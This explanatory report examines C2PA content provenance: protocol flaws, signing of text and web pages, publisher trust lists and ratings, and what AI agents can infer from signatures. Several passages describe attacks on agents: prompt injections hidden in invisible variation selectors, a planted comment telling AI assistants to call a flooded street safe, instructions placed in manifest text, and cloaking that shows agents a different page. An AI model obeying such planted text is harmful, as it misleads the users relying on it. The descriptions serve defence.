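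Golaszewski and colleagues also carried out the first formal-methods analysis of C2PA's core protocols, using the Cryptographic Protocol Shapes Analyzer (CPSA). Researchers write a mathematical model of the messages that participants exchange and the keys they hold. They then give CPSA part of a run, such as a validator accepting a manifest, and it searches for everything else that could have happened. *Cryptographic Binding Should Not Be Optional* (2025), which used CPSA to study a login standard, states that if the search finishes, it has provably found every essentially different way for the protocol to run. A run in which the validator accepts something the camera never produced reveals a flaw.

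In the models, a claim's assertions are always the same for the signing device and the validator, but its time-stamp may not be. Nothing in the signed data refers to the time-stamp, so someone can replace it, and validators then display the new date without a warning. An attacker could use this to cast doubt on when the newspaper signed its flood picture.

The researchers tested C2PA against two goals they took from the specification and three they considered essential to any such system. They concluded that it met none of them:

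| Goal | Source of the goal | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Validators detect tampering with the credentials | C2PA | Some accept signatures from revoked certificates |
| Validators detect changes to the file outside the exclusion ranges | C2PA | Some accept signatures from revoked certificates |
| The signing device and the validator agree on the time-stamp | Researchers | An attacker can replace the time-stamp |
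| Validators with the same version and trust lists reach the same verdict | Researchers | Conforming validators contradict each other |
| Validators detect a change to any part of the file | Researchers | Data in an exclusion range can change unnoticed |

The most serious problem is revocation. When someone compromises a signing key, the issuer can revoke the certificate, but C2PA makes checking for revocation optional for validators. This is to protect privacy, because the only method C2PA allows involves querying the issuer online about a certificate. Golaszewski and colleagues would make the check compulsory and permit downloadable lists of revoked certificates, which they consider better for privacy.

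Photographer Adam Horshack showed that a Nikon Z6 III could sign an AI-generated image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, one conforming validator still reported the signature as valid and another reported it as invalid, but neither indicated that the certificate had been revoked.

Still, "none of the goals" makes the failure on the first two goals sound worse than the evidence shows. C2PA's own goals fail when an attacker has a compromised key and the validator doesn't check for revocation, but someone without a working key can't rewrite the newspaper's list of edits unnoticed. In a talk two months earlier, Golaszewski and Krawetz (2026) credited C2PA with making its assertions tamper-evident but argued that this was not enough.

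An attacker can exploit exclusion ranges, the parts of a file that the signed hash doesn't cover, without stealing a signing key. Researchers changed the location in a photograph from a Pixel 10 Pro this way, and a conforming validator displayed the false location without a warning. In a picture of a flood, the location may be the most important fact.

Signed files can also become unverifiable with age. One image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed verification in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had altered the file. This could be a problem for election records, which US law requires officials to keep for 22 months.

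Golaszewski and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the conformance program, which they say relies largely on what companies report about their own products and doesn't examine the source code. Two products that had passed the program gave contradictory verdicts on the Nikon image, although C2PA says the program "guarantees interoperability".

The researchers say that the Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the specification, which C2PA dates to December 2025, adopted some of their suggestions. They had complained that manifests didn't state which version of the specification they followed. Version 2.3 lets software declare this but doesn't require it. The researchers had also found that the Pixel 10's initial software left standard photo data, such as camera settings, out of its signed claims. Google's changes were evidently incomplete, since the altered location came from a Pixel 10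 Pro. Version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of the team's concerns.

The team advises against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. Krawetz has criticised the standard for years and runs a competing kind of service, which analyses pictures for signs of editing, while Microsoft helped to found C2PA. But the disputed behaviour is easy to test, and AI developers can avoid several of the problems in their own validators by checking for revoked certificates, updating their trust lists and ignoring anything in an exclusion range. They can't make an old time-stamp trustworthy or restore an expired signature.

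### Valid records that mislead

According to C2PA, a successful check shows that the record is well formed, that nobody has tampered with it, that it belongs to the file and that the signer's certificate traces to the trust list. C2PA says that it doesn't judge whether the information is true and that the standard is not a "cure-all for misinformation". Golaszewski and colleagues argue that some promotional material contains promises that go beyond this.

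Even an accurate record can mislead viewers. Young and colleagues describe an attacker who uses an AI tool to make a trivial edit to a genuine photograph. The tool correctly records that it modified the picture, a website labels it "AI", and viewers dismiss a real event as fake. A validator can limit the damage by showing which part of the picture changed and a thumbnail of the original. If the platform kept the manifest, an agent has an advantage over these viewers because it can read the whole manifest instead of just the label.

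*Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) also examines files whose watermark and manifest disagree. A picture might carry an AI generator's watermark alongside a valid manifest that describes it as a photograph. An agent that checks only the manifest would accept the picture, so agents should check both and treat a conflict as unresolved.

### Use to an agent that reads mostly text

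In ordinary use, many agents will never run these checks. A search service typically gives the model short passages of text without the image files. An agent that operates a browser may see the images, but only in a screenshot, which is a new image without the original manifest. To verify anything, the agent has to download the original file and pass it to a validator. Otherwise it may mistake a Content Credentials icon that someone pasted onto the image for proof.

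Even an agent that downloads every picture will rarely find a manifest. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials*, a monitoring page from the news industry's technical standards body, found manifests in 15 of 6,845 images, so a missing manifest means very little. An agent can also run an AI detector on an unsigned picture, but the detector's errors are harder to predict. Young and colleagues estimate that Microsoft's own detectors are roughly 95% accurate on images from known generators when nobody is trying to fool them. They also cite tests in which off-the-shelf tools had a precision below 70%, meaning that more than three in ten images flagged as AI-generated were real.

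A valid manifest covers only the picture, so a Pravda site could place a genuine, signed photograph next to an invented story. If a search engine ranked pages with Content Credentials higher, such sites could easily make themselves look more reliable. Version 2.3 of the standard extends manifests to plain text, but a signed article can still be false.

Content Credentials are most useful to an agent when the answer depends on a particular picture. An insurer's agent could check whether a photograph of storm damage has changed since a camera signed it, and a shopping agent could see that a seller used AI to make a lawn look greener. Both agents should tell the user what they verified, such as "unchanged since this camera signed it", and the insurer's agent should look elsewhere for evidence of when and where the damage happened.

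## Signatures for text and web pages

A photograph is usually shared as one file, so its manifest may stay with it, but text is rarely shared whole. People copy a paragraph into an email, websites reformat it, and search services typically remove a page's layout and cut the rest into short passages before a model reads it. Each of these steps changes the data that the publisher signed, even if every word stays the same.

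Approximate matching, which can reconnect a compressed photograph with its manifest, is also riskier for text. Deleting the word "not" can reverse an article's meaning while barely changing its resemblance to the original.

### Three ways to attach a manifest

Version 2.4 of the C2PA standard defines three methods for text. Encypher, a company that sells signing services and describes itself as the author of C2PA's text specification, maintains free software for all three.

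Suppose the newspaper that photographed the flood also publishes this short article:

*The river flooded the high street on Tuesday. Firefighters moved 40 people to a school. The council has not said when the street will reopen.*

For a web page, the newspaper's software adds an element to the HTML file's head, which browsers read but don't display. The element is either a script that contains the whole manifest or a link to it. The standard prefers the link, according to writerslogic's *c2pa-html*, the documentation for another software library. The signed hash covers the exact bytes of the page, except for a script element that contains the manifest. It does cover a link element, so nobody can point the page to a different manifest without breaking the match.

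The method for structured text suits files that allow comments or have settings at the top, such as program code and Markdown (a simple format for web writing). The software inserts a block containing the manifest or its address between two fixed lines, BEGIN C2PA MANIFEST and END C2PA MANIFEST. Documentation for the *c2pa-structured-text* library gives versions of this block for many comment styles, including the notes in subtitle files.

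Plain text has no head and no comments, so the third method hides the manifest in the text itself. It uses variation selectors, invisible characters that normally follow another character and set its form, such as whether a heart appears as a simple symbol or a coloured emoji. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, has 256 variation selectors, one for each possible value of a byte. The software can write each byte of the manifest as one invisible character and add them all to the end of the article. A 10-kilobyte manifest becomes about 10,000 invisible characters, which take up nearly 40 kilobytes in UTF-8, the web's usual text encoding.

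Before computing the hash, the software removes this run of invisible characters and converts the text to a standard form called NFC, in which an "é" is always one character, even if the copied text stored it as an "e" followed by an accent. The conversion doesn't undo a changed line break or a straightened quotation mark. According to WritersLogic's *c2pa_unstructured_text*, the C2PA specification reserves the invisible method for cases where no other method is feasible.

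### What survives copying and quotation

The position of the manifest and the rules for the hash determine what an agent can still verify after someone reuses the flood article:

| What happens to the article | HTML page | Markdown file with a manifest block | Plain text with invisible characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent downloads the original file | Verifies | Verifies | Verifies |
| Software reformats it without changing a word | Hash fails | Hash fails | Hash fails if spacing or punctuation changes |
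| A reader copies the whole article from the screen | No manifest | No manifest | Verifies if the copy is exact and includes the invisible characters |
| A reader quotes the first sentence | No manifest | No manifest | No manifest |
| A reader quotes the last sentence | No manifest | No manifest | The manifest may come along, but the hash fails |
| A search service converts it to text for a model | Usually no manifest | No manifest, or the hash fails | Depends on what the converter keeps |

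None of the methods can verify a quotation, because the hash covers the whole article. If a blogger misquotes the newspaper as writing that the council "has said" when the street will reopen, an agent sees unsigned text, just as it would if the quotation were accurate. A link to the original would be more useful, since the agent could compare the quotation with the article. C2PA (2026) lets a manifest identify particular ranges of text, for example to show where an edit took place. But the hash must cover everything except the manifest and the file's metadata, so a publisher can't use it to sign each sentence separately.

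Problems also arise when an agent pastes two complete signed articles into one document, because Encypher's software finds two invisible manifests and reports an error.

A search company could avoid much of this by verifying pages when its crawler downloads them, before cutting them into passages. It could then send the result of the check to the agent with each passage. The agent would have to trust the search company's check, and the crawler would have to receive exactly the bytes that the newspaper signed. WritersLogic warns that a content management system or delivery network can break the match just by changing the style of quotation marks in the HTML. The newspaper therefore has to sign the page after the last program has changed it, which may mean giving a signing key to an outside delivery company.

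### The Unicode objection

Constable and Hadley (2026), in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, raised the invisible method with the technical committee that maintains Unicode. They found that C2PA uses valid characters but breaks Unicode's binding requirements for variation selector sequences. A variation selector is meant to choose the form of the preceding character, while C2PA uses a long run of them to encode a manifest. They also note that Unicode's section on variation selectors doesn't explicitly mention conformance, and they ask whether the standard is clear enough.

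The committee had already considered a proposal for two invisible characters that would declare the use of AI in plain text. It broadly agreed with a working group that such information belongs in markup, the codes that formats like HTML place around text. The group warned that invisible control characters can disrupt text search and display, and pointed to earlier attempts that Unicode had deprecated or abandoned, such as characters that marked a text's language.

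Constable and Hadley concede that this argument is weaker against C2PA's design, which is unlikely to disrupt searching or display. The scheme can work today even though it breaks the rules. The longer-term risk is that a text editor or messaging app will delete these sequences. Programmers who follow Unicode don't have to preserve them, so a publisher would have no grounds for complaint.

The paper suggests that C2PA didn't ask Unicode for feedback, and that EU rules on marking AI-generated text may have made the work urgent. Microsoft planned to argue that those rules shouldn't apply to plain text.

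### Who signs text today

The most ambitious attempt to bring text signing to ordinary publishers was a March 2026 proposal to add it to the official AI plugin for WordPress, a widely used program for running websites. The proposal, *feat: Content Provenance experiment*, came from erik-sv, a developer who runs Encypher and co-chairs C2PA's text task force. The code would use invisible characters to sign every post automatically when its author published or updated it.

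Much of the discussion concerned who should sign. A site could create its own key for free, but its signature wouldn't trace to the C2PA trust list. A publisher could instead buy a certificate in its own name, which one WordPress reviewer considered unrealistic for most sites. WordPress could also sign for every site, which would require no effort from site owners, but the signature would show only that someone published the post through WordPress, without identifying the site.

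Reviewers also found that an early version reported a post as verified if the text's hash appeared anywhere in the manifest, without ever checking the signature. Anyone could have made a fake manifest that passed. The developer later added a signature check.

A reviewer found another fault when using the plugin's other AI features on a signed post. The input for each request rose from about 800 tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) to about 90,000. In response, the developer moved the signed copy to a separate database field so that other plugins would read clean text. But WordPress would still insert the invisible characters when it displayed the post, so an outside agent could receive them.

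On 18 May 2026 the project postponed the proposal to an unspecified future release without having merged the code. The C2PA feature released in October only detects credentials in uploaded images, according to WordPress' *What's new in AI 1.5.0* (2026). It doesn't verify them or sign anything.

Other WordPress plugins mostly sign media. IPTC's plugin signs a post's images and videos at publication, and IPTC uses it for its own news posts. A plugin from ContentAuth signs files in a site's media library. TIP Protocol's plugin signs the final text of an article, but outside the C2PA standard. It labels each article as written by a human, by AI or by both, and stores a permanent record on the open TIP network. An agent would have to support TIP separately from C2PA.

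Tools for signing text are easier to find than publishers that use them. Encypher's proposal lists Google, the BBC and OpenAI as users of the content authenticity "ecosystem", but that ecosystem also covers pictures and video, so the list isn't evidence that any of them signs articles.

### Invisible characters and hidden instructions

The WordPress test shows that cost is one reason for an agent developer to delete invisible characters. Security is another, because a run of variation selectors can encode any message, including a prompt injection that a model might decode and follow.

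A filter that deletes every variation selector removes both this channel and the newspaper's manifest. It may also change some emoji and uncommon forms of Chinese characters. Deleting only long runs of selectors would leave those characters intact, but a C2PA manifest is also a long run, so a filter can't use length to distinguish it from an attack.

The developer can reduce the conflict by checking the signature before deleting the characters that carry it. Encypher's software returns the manifest and the clean text separately, so an agent could verify the manifest and then give the model only the clean text and the result of the check. This works only if every service between the newspaper and the agent preserves the characters. If a search company deletes them first, the article will look unsigned to the agent.

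The publisher can write descriptions in the manifest, and a dishonest publisher could include instructions for the agent. The agent should therefore extract only a few fixed facts, such as the signer's name and the date, and not pass any free text to the model.

### Why a signed page can still be hostile

Even if the newspaper's signature reaches the agent intact, the newspaper could have invented the flood. A shared WordPress signature would be especially unhelpful for judging accuracy, because a propaganda site on WordPress could get the same one as a careful local newspaper.

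An honest newspaper's page can also contain an attack written by someone else. Suppose a reader posts a comment under the flood article telling AI assistants to report that the high street is safe to drive on. If the server includes comments in the HTML page, the signed hash covers them. After each new comment, the newspaper must either sign the page again, including the reader's instruction, or let verification fail. If a script loads the comments later, the signature stays valid, but the agent also reads text that the signature doesn't cover.

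Signing only the article's text is safer, provided the agent keeps the article and the comments apart. The need to separate them became more obvious in October 2026, when WordPress's AI plugin began including approved comments in the Markdown version of a post. A moderator may reject a comment that contains an obvious instruction but approve one that hides it in invisible characters.

A hacker who takes over the newspaper's publishing system can get a valid signature by publishing an article. The proposed WordPress code, for example, would have signed it automatically. If the site used its own key, the hacker might also have copied the key from the site's database and signed articles elsewhere. Signatures are more useful against someone who has no access to the key and alters the article after publication, such as an intruder at the delivery network. They can also help an editor find which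 pages an intruder changed directly in the database.

Finally, a server can show agents a different page from the one people see, a practice known as cloaking. Many agents identify themselves by name when they request a page, and a server may recognise others by their network addresses. A dishonest site could give human visitors a fair comparison of weedkillers and give agents one that recommends its own product. It could put valid signatures on both. A user who opened the cited page to check the agent's answer would see the fair version.

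Cloaking is harder to spot when versions of a page differ for legitimate reasons. According to *What's new in AI 1.4.0* (WordPress, 2026), WordPress's AI plugin can publish Markdown versions of posts for AI systems alongside the HTML pages. A hash of the HTML page doesn't cover the Markdown file, so the publisher has to sign both. Someone still has to compare the two versions to check whether they make the same claims.

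### Public logs of what a site serves

Developers of encrypted messaging sites face a similar problem. A server could send altered code to one targeted user and normal code to everyone else, with little risk that anyone would notice. Rosenberg, in *Improving the trustworthiness of Javascript on the Web*, describes a response from Cloudflare, Mozilla and others called Web Application Integrity, Consistency and Transparency (WAICT). It works as follows:

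1. The site lists the hashes of its files in an integrity manifest, which is separate from a C2PA manifest.
2. It sends the hash of this list to a public log.
3. Independent organisations called witnesses check that the log's operator has only added entries, and then sign the new version.
4. When a browser opens the site, the server sends the list with proof that it is in the log.
5. The browser checks the proof and the witnesses' signatures, and blocks code whose hash isn't on the list.

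Each site's log is a hash chain. If *m*₃ is the third entry and *h*₂ is the chain's hash after two entries, the next hash is *h*₃ = *H*(*h*₂, *m*₃), where *H* is the hash function. Changing an old entry would change every later hash, so a witness that had saved one of those hashes would notice. Browsers also carry a list of participating sites, so a hacker cannot escape the checks by no longer sending the proof. If a site withdraws, the log keeps a dated record of the withdrawal for a while.

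Suppose the newspaper joined such a system and the logs covered its articles. The newspaper would have to list any second version of the flood article publicly before showing it to agents, and an auditor could find it there. Rosenberg acknowledges that the log doesn't detect malicious code or stop a site from distributing it. The design also allows a few valid versions at once, since an auditor could handle a small number, such as eight. A site could therefore serve one version to people and another to agents and pass every automatic check, though the log would show both.

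WAICT's developers are mainly concerned with code, however. The policy in Rosenberg's example enforces the rules for scripts and WebAssembly, another kind of program that runs in browsers. A site could keep its code unchanged and serve agents different article text. Covering the text would require logging every article and correction, and pages that a server personalises for each reader would rarely match a fixed list of hashes. An agent that downloads pages without a browser that supports WAICT wouldn't run the checks. Participation is also voluntary, so the system is better at exposing a break-in at an honest site than at catching a dishonest one.

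Mozilla's *Trustworthy JavaScript for the Open Web* (2026) describes an early working prototype. Users have to switch it on in Firefox Nightly, the browser's test version. A demonstration site uses it to protect encrypted video calls. Huigens (2026), a contributor to the project, reports that the specifications were still drafts in June.

Comparing what different visitors receive would be a more direct test for cloaking. In *Checking Resource Consistency with HTTP Mirrors*, Beurdouche, Finkel and colleagues (2023) proposed a standard way to fetch a web resource through a mirror, an intermediary that supplies its own copy, so that a program could check whether it had received the same thing as everyone else. They intended it for encryption keys, which should be identical for every user. Their draft expired in April 2024. News pages often differ for innocent reasons, such as local advertisements,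 so an agent would have to compare only the article text. The mirror would also have to look like an ordinary visitor to the site.

### Proposals for an agent-first web

Bandara and colleagues propose that, during a transition, websites offer separate versions for agents alongside human-readable pages. Agents would state in each request who they are, whom they represent and what they want to do. Servers could use this information to choose the right format and limit heavy traffic, but a dishonest operator would also learn exactly when to cloak, and perhaps what the user planned to buy.

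The proposed chain of signed records could show where the agent version came from. It wouldn't by itself show that the human version makes the same claims, so someone would still have to compare them. The design has not been implemented.

Egami and Hamasaki (2026), in *A Prompt-Aware Structuring Framework for Reliable Reuse of AI-Generated Content*, built and tested software for the narrower task of attaching a signed record to AI-generated text. The record includes the prompt, the model, its settings and a confidence score. They had three larger models answer the same prompts, then trained a small model on selected answers. The small model met 47.3% of the requirements in the test prompts when a program had used the records to pick the best training answer to each prompt, and 45.5% when the answers had been chosen at random.

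That is a small gain in the quality of training data, and it is little evidence of how the system would handle manipulated sources. Egami and Hamasaki have not yet tested it with malicious agents, and a dishonest publisher could sign a false prompt. They acknowledge that the benefits go mainly to people who reuse the text, so the publisher has little reason to attach a record, and a company that uses AI to write fake product comparisons has a good reason to leave it out.

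## Lists, certificates and ratings that vouch for publishers

A signature can confirm a publisher's name, but the name is little help to an agent that doesn't know the publisher. A small news site in Cameroon, for example, may be careful or careless. Several organisations offer to vouch for publishers. IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, confirms their identities. The Journalism Trust Initiative sets rules for how newsrooms should operate and has outsiders certify the newsrooms. NewsGuard, the company that ran the March 2025 chatbot audit, rates how reliable news sites are.

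### Confirming who published a file

Early versions of the C2PA standard let a news publisher sign a manifest in its own name. Version 2.0, released in January 2024, removed all references to the identity of people and organisations, according to *C2PA and Media Provenance updates* (Quinn, 2025). The BBC and a few other publishers could still sign manifests with their own certificates in September 2024, but C2PA's conformance program has since limited signing to approved hardware and software.

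The Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG), a separate standards group, restored the publisher's name with an extra statement called an identity assertion. The publishing software signs a picture's manifest, and the publisher can now sign the identity assertion with a second certificate. The publisher's signature covers the hash that ties the manifest to the file, so nobody can move the assertion to another picture unnoticed. The signature can also cover the caption, credit and usage rights.

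The second certificate needs its own trust list. IPTC maintains one, the Verified News Publishers List, and CAWG requires every compliant validator to support it, according to IPTC (2026). IPTC publishes the list as a file of certificates that validators can load. An agent's validator would check the software's certificate against C2PA's list and the publisher's certificate against IPTC's.

To join, a publisher applies to IPTC and gets a certificate from a company that IPTC endorses. The IPTC application procedure lets members of IPTC or the European Broadcasting Union email a self-certification form from an address already known to belong to a member. Other applicants must prove that they are senior officers of the organisation or have authority from one. Under IPTC (2024), approval lasted one year and could be withdrawn for reasons such as false details on the form or someone else using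 the publisher's key. IPTC updated its rules for verifying publishers in October 2026.

The IPTC list confirms a publisher's identity. IPTC (2024) makes no claim about the truth of what listed publishers produce and will not revoke a certificate for editorial reasons.

Identity checks target impersonation, which doesn't require AI. In Digital Watch's *Lightning Talk #91 Inclusion of the Global Majority in C2pa Technology* (2025), the BBC engineer Charlie Halford showed three videos that combined genuine footage with a false message and the BBC's logo and typeface. Khalifa Said Rashid, editor of the Tanzanian news site The Chanzo, said that readers struggle to recognise fakes that use the site's logo and colours. Forgers can't produce a valid identity assertion without the publisher's key, but they don't need one as long as viewers and agents accept unsigned videos.

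### Describing how a newsroom works

Reporters Without Borders started the Journalism Trust Initiative (JTI), and the European Committee for Standardization published the JTI standard in December 2019. An outlet commits to a declaration on ethical journalism, then answers a questionnaire about its ownership, management, sources of revenue, editorial rules and how it corrects errors. The standard also covers how outlets handle AI-generated content. JTI's software turns the answers into a public report, and an independent certification body can check them. Anyone who disputes an answer complains to the outlet first and then to the certifier.

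The report contains facts an agent could use directly. The Journalism Trust Initiative's *Basic Requirements on Media's Identity* calls for an outlet to list every brand name it uses and every web address where it publishes. An agent that finds an article under a certified newspaper's name at an unlisted address has reason to suspect a copy or a fake.

The Journalism Trust Initiative's *FAQ* describes the scheme as a standard for good governance, self-regulation and independence. The scheme assesses an outlet's procedures, so certification doesn't mean anyone has checked a particular article. An outlet with an excellent corrections policy still publishes errors, and an agent may read an article before the correction appears. The agent also has to distinguish a report based only on the outlet's own answers from one that an outside body has certified.

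### Judging whether a site is reliable

NewsGuard's analysts read a site and score it from 0 to 100 on nine pass-or-fail criteria. The largest, worth 22 points, is not repeatedly publishing false or egregiously misleading content. Gathering and presenting information responsibly is worth another 18. Disclosure of ownership, labelling of advertisements and similar transparency measures are together worth 25. NewsGuard publishes its reasons with the score and asks a site for comment before criticising it.

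A site's total score can hide whether it repeatedly publishes falsehoods, which is what an agent most needs to know. By these weights, a site that does so but meets the other eight criteria would score 78. In practice it would probably fail on responsible reporting too, and score 60. An agent developer who uses the ratings should therefore check the result for each criterion as well as the total.

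The three schemes differ in what they vouch for and in how a program can use them:

| | IPTC list with CAWG identity assertion | Journalism Trust Initiative | NewsGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it asserts | This publisher stands behind this file | The outlet discloses who runs and funds it and follows set procedures | The site meets or fails each of nine criteria |
| Who decides | IPTC and a certificate company | The outlet answers; a certification body checks | NewsGuard's analysts |
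| Cost to the publisher | A yearly certificate and changes to publishing systems | Staff time and an outside audit | No fee |
| How a machine reads it | Checks a signature in the file against a list of certificates | Looks up the outlet's published answers and web addresses | Looks up the site in data licensed from NewsGuard |

Agence France-Presse (AFP) is on IPTC's list and has also published a Journalism Trust Initiative (JTI) report. If an AFP photograph with an identity assertion appears on a stranger's blog, an agent can still trace it to AFP, provided the blog's software kept the manifest. The JTI report and the NewsGuard rating apply to AFP as an outlet and don't depend on anything in the file, but the agent can use them only if it knows the picture came from AFP. If it looks up only the blog's address, it will probably find nothing.

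Publishers can also describe their procedures in an article's metadata. IPTC guidelines explain how to include "trust indicators" there, such as a link to a corrections policy. A propaganda site can write a corrections policy too, so these indicators mean little until someone outside the publisher checks them.

### How many publishers take part

IPTC names eight publishers on its list: the BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada, WDR, Deutsche Welle, AFP, France Télévisions, NTB and RTÉ. All are broadcasters or news agencies from Europe or Canada. More are joining.

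France Télévisions was the first news provider to sign its daily output routinely, according to IPTC's *FranceTV sign news broadcasts using C2PA*. It publishes signed copies of its 1 p.m. and 8 p.m. news programmes on a dedicated page of its news site. On 6 October 2026, the UK government announced a few-week trial of C2PA on some of its digital content. At a meeting in Tokyo that month, a Japanese broadcaster revealed that it had used C2PA in production for a year, IPTC reports.

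IPTC measures wider use with Metawatch, a monthly crawl of news sites. The crawler downloads the lead image from up to 20 recent articles per site, according to IPTC's *About Metawatch* (2026). The July 2026 crawl found manifests on 15 of 6,845 images, or 0.22%.

Even those 15 are little evidence that newsrooms sign their own work. IPTC found that OpenAI had signed six of the images, IPTC itself four, Adobe three and Canva, a design program, two. IPTC's four came from its own website, so every manifest from the other sites in the sample came from an AI company or a maker of design software. OpenAI signs pictures that its models generate, so an agent that took any manifest as a mark of genuine news photography would often be wrong.

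Metawatch doesn't yet read CAWG identity assertions, so if a newspaper signs with a commercial tool and adds its own name in an assertion, as IPTC recommends, the crawl records only the tool's certificate. It also skips video and any pictures further down the page, so it would miss France Télévisions' signed programmes. When a manifest is missing, a single download can't show whether the publisher never added one or a delivery network stripped it out.

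By November the share had risen to 0.54%, or about 40 of 7,350 images from 477 sites, according to IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026). The same crawl found manifests on four images from IPTC's own site and classed all four as invalid, without giving the reason. IPTC had already taken its signing tool through C2PA's conformance program, so a publisher that follows the official route can still have its signatures rejected.

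### What it costs a newsroom

A certificate for signing identity assertions costs a few hundred to a few thousand dollars or euros a year, according to IPTC's July 2026 answers to publishers. Most of the expense comes from connecting the signing software to the newsroom's other systems, including those that resize and deliver images.

A publisher can put its own signing tool through the conformance program or buy one that has already passed. IPTC lists seven commercial products that fit into a newsroom's workflow, but it knows of only one, Trufo's, with built-in support for identity assertions. A newsroom that chooses another may need its own software to add the publisher's name. In April, IPTC presented plans for a basic tool that would both sign content and add the publisher's name.

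Outside help can bring the cost down, though few small newsrooms can count on as much as Ukraine's public broadcaster, Suspilne, received. It launched a test version for photographs with a grant from BBC Media Action, the BBC's international charity, which paid for two C2PA cameras and subscriptions to digital services. The certificate company SSL.com supplied its certificates free, and BBC engineers supported the project.

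Publishers that go ahead may gain some trust from readers. In a study by the universities of Bergen and Amsterdam, more than 6,000 people in Britain, the United States and Norway generally trusted a publisher more when they saw more provenance information, IPTC reports. Publishers don't get this benefit on platforms that hide or remove the information. At the same event, Angela Pacienza, executive editor of Toronto's *Globe and Mail*, told publishers that "big tech is not going to help us".

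### What a missing signature tells an agent

IPTC hopes that one day the absence of C2PA data will itself be a sign that content might not be trustworthy. Whether it can be depends on how many honest publishers sign. Odds make this easy to work out. If one item in 100 is manipulated, the odds of manipulation are 1 to 99. When an agent finds no signature, it should update them like this:

new odds = old odds × (share of manipulated items without a signature ÷ share of honest items without a signature)

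If the July figure of 0.22% is the share of honest items with signatures, and no manipulated items have them, then all manipulated items and 99.78% of honest ones are unsigned. A missing signature therefore multiplies the odds that an item is manipulated by only 1/0.9978, or about 1.002.

Now suppose that 95% of honest items and 5% of manipulated ones have signatures. The missing signature then multiplies the odds by 0.95 ÷ 0.05, or 19. That second pair of figures is invented, and so is the 50% in this table:

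| Honest items signed | Manipulated items signed | Effect of a missing signature on the odds | Chance of manipulation, if 1% before |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.22% (July 2026) | 0% | × 1.002 | 1.002% |
| 0.54% (November 2026) | 0% | × 1.005 | 1.005% |
| 50% | 0% | × 2 | 2% |
| 95% | 5% | × 19 | 16% |

The top two rows overstate the value of signatures because they assume that nobody ever signs a manipulated item. They also assume that lead images on news sites are typical of everything an agent reads. If manipulators signed as often as honest publishers, an agent could learn nothing from a missing signature at any level of adoption.

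The benefit also comes late. If no manipulated items are signed, a missing signature doubles the odds that an item is manipulated only once half of all honest items are signed, and multiplies them by ten only at 90%. A publisher that signs today therefore does little to make unsigned manipulated items look suspicious. Even in the invented 95% case, about five in six of the items an agent rejected for being unsigned would be honest, because honest items far outnumber manipulated ones.

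An agent can learn much more from a missing signature if it knows how often a particular publisher signs. Suppose France Télévisions signed 99% of the programmes on its dedicated page and a forger could sign none. A forged programme on that page would then be 100 times as likely to be unsigned as a genuine one, however few other publishers sign. On a social platform that strips the manifest from nine in ten genuine copies, it would be only about 1.1 times as likely. These figures are invented too, but they suggest that when a video is attributed to a publisher known to sign, the agent should look for the original on the publisher's own site before drawing any conclusion from a missing signature.

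### Small and exiled outlets

The more a missing signature counts against an item, the more it hurts honest publishers that can't sign. If 95% of honest items are signed, the other 5% would probably come disproportionately from outlets with little money or no secure legal status.

IPTC's rules create obstacles for some publishers. Its December 2024 policy said that applications were not "open". IPTC considered how easily it could prove an applicant's identity and whether the list already served the applicant's market. By July 2026 any news publisher could start an application with a short form, but IPTC still had to approve it. The certificate company must also confirm that the applicant is a real organisation registered in a supported jurisdiction. A newsroom that a government has banned may have lost its registration at home and may not yet have registered abroad.

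Disclosure can also be dangerous. JTI's questionnaire asks for a postal address and telephone number. AFP can publish these with little concern, but doing so could put someone at risk when reporters are in hiding or have relatives still in the country they fled.

IPTC replies that a trusted intermediary can sign for people who need protection. A source or photographer proves their identity privately to a news organisation. The organisation removes all existing C2PA data, adds only the details it is willing to vouch for, and signs the result. This protects the person and authenticates the picture, but an exiled outlet that relies on this process still depends on a larger one and builds no record under its own name.

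NewsGuard's ratings avoid the problem of fees because it earns money by licensing them to technology companies, advertisers and others. But its analysts can read only a limited number of sites, and they have most reason to start with the popular ones. Agent developers can limit the harm under all three schemes by treating "not assessed" separately from "assessed and found unreliable". An unlisted outlet would then lose the benefit of a good assessment but would not be penalized as a fake.

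### State media that pass an identity check

A state news agency is usually a registered organisation with known officers, so it could meet an identity test more easily than an exiled newsroom. Such agencies already take part in the industry's technical work. IPTC's *Autumn Meeting 2025* (2025) lists a talk by Xinhua, China's state news agency. None of the eight publishers that IPTC names is a Chinese or Russian state outlet. IPTC could refuse to approve one, but if it did approve one, it couldn't later remove that outlet for publishing propaganda.

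The policy is reasonable because, if IPTC could expel publishers over their journalism, governments and rival outlets would press it to do so, and each decision would turn a list that verifies identity into a judgment of content. A verified name is also useful when the publisher is a propaganda outlet, because an agent can then tell the user, for example, that a claim about Taiwan comes from the Chinese government's agency.

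Agents or readers may mistake "verified" for "reliable". In the study of 6,000 people, brands that started with less trust gained more from provenance information. That helps an honest newcomer, but it might also help a state outlet. In the earlier tests by Li and colleagues, state media articles shifted models' answers, which suggests that models could make the same mistake. An agent should therefore pair the publisher's name with facts about who owns and funds it. JTI collects those facts, but only from outlets that volunteer them.

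The Pravda network would have more trouble than Xinhua passing an identity check, because its sites hide who runs them and Western certificate companies would probably refuse to serve TigerWeb, which is under EU sanctions. Lacking a certificate would do the network little harm, though, while almost all other publishers are unsigned too.

### The American dispute over ratings

Reliability ratings help an agent most directly, but they also cause the most political controversy. American conservatives accuse NewsGuard of marking down right-leaning outlets and steering advertisers away from them. NewsGuard replies that it applies the same criteria to every site and that some conservative outlets score higher than liberal competitors.

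The dispute has led to government action. In November 2024 Brendan Carr, who was about to become chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, wrote to Alphabet, Apple, Meta and Microsoft to question their dealings with NewsGuard. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demanded documents from the company. The FTC also attached a condition to the merger of the advertising groups Omnicom and Interpublic. It restricts the merged company from directing advertising based on publishers' political views or on journalistic standards set by a third party, including ratings like NewsGuard's.

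NewsGuard sued the FTC in federal court in Washington in February 2026, arguing that the agency was punishing it for its opinions about news sites, in violation of the First Amendment. The FTC says its actions protect against coordinated advertising boycotts. The merger condition applies to advertising, so it doesn't stop a search company or AI developer from using the ratings.

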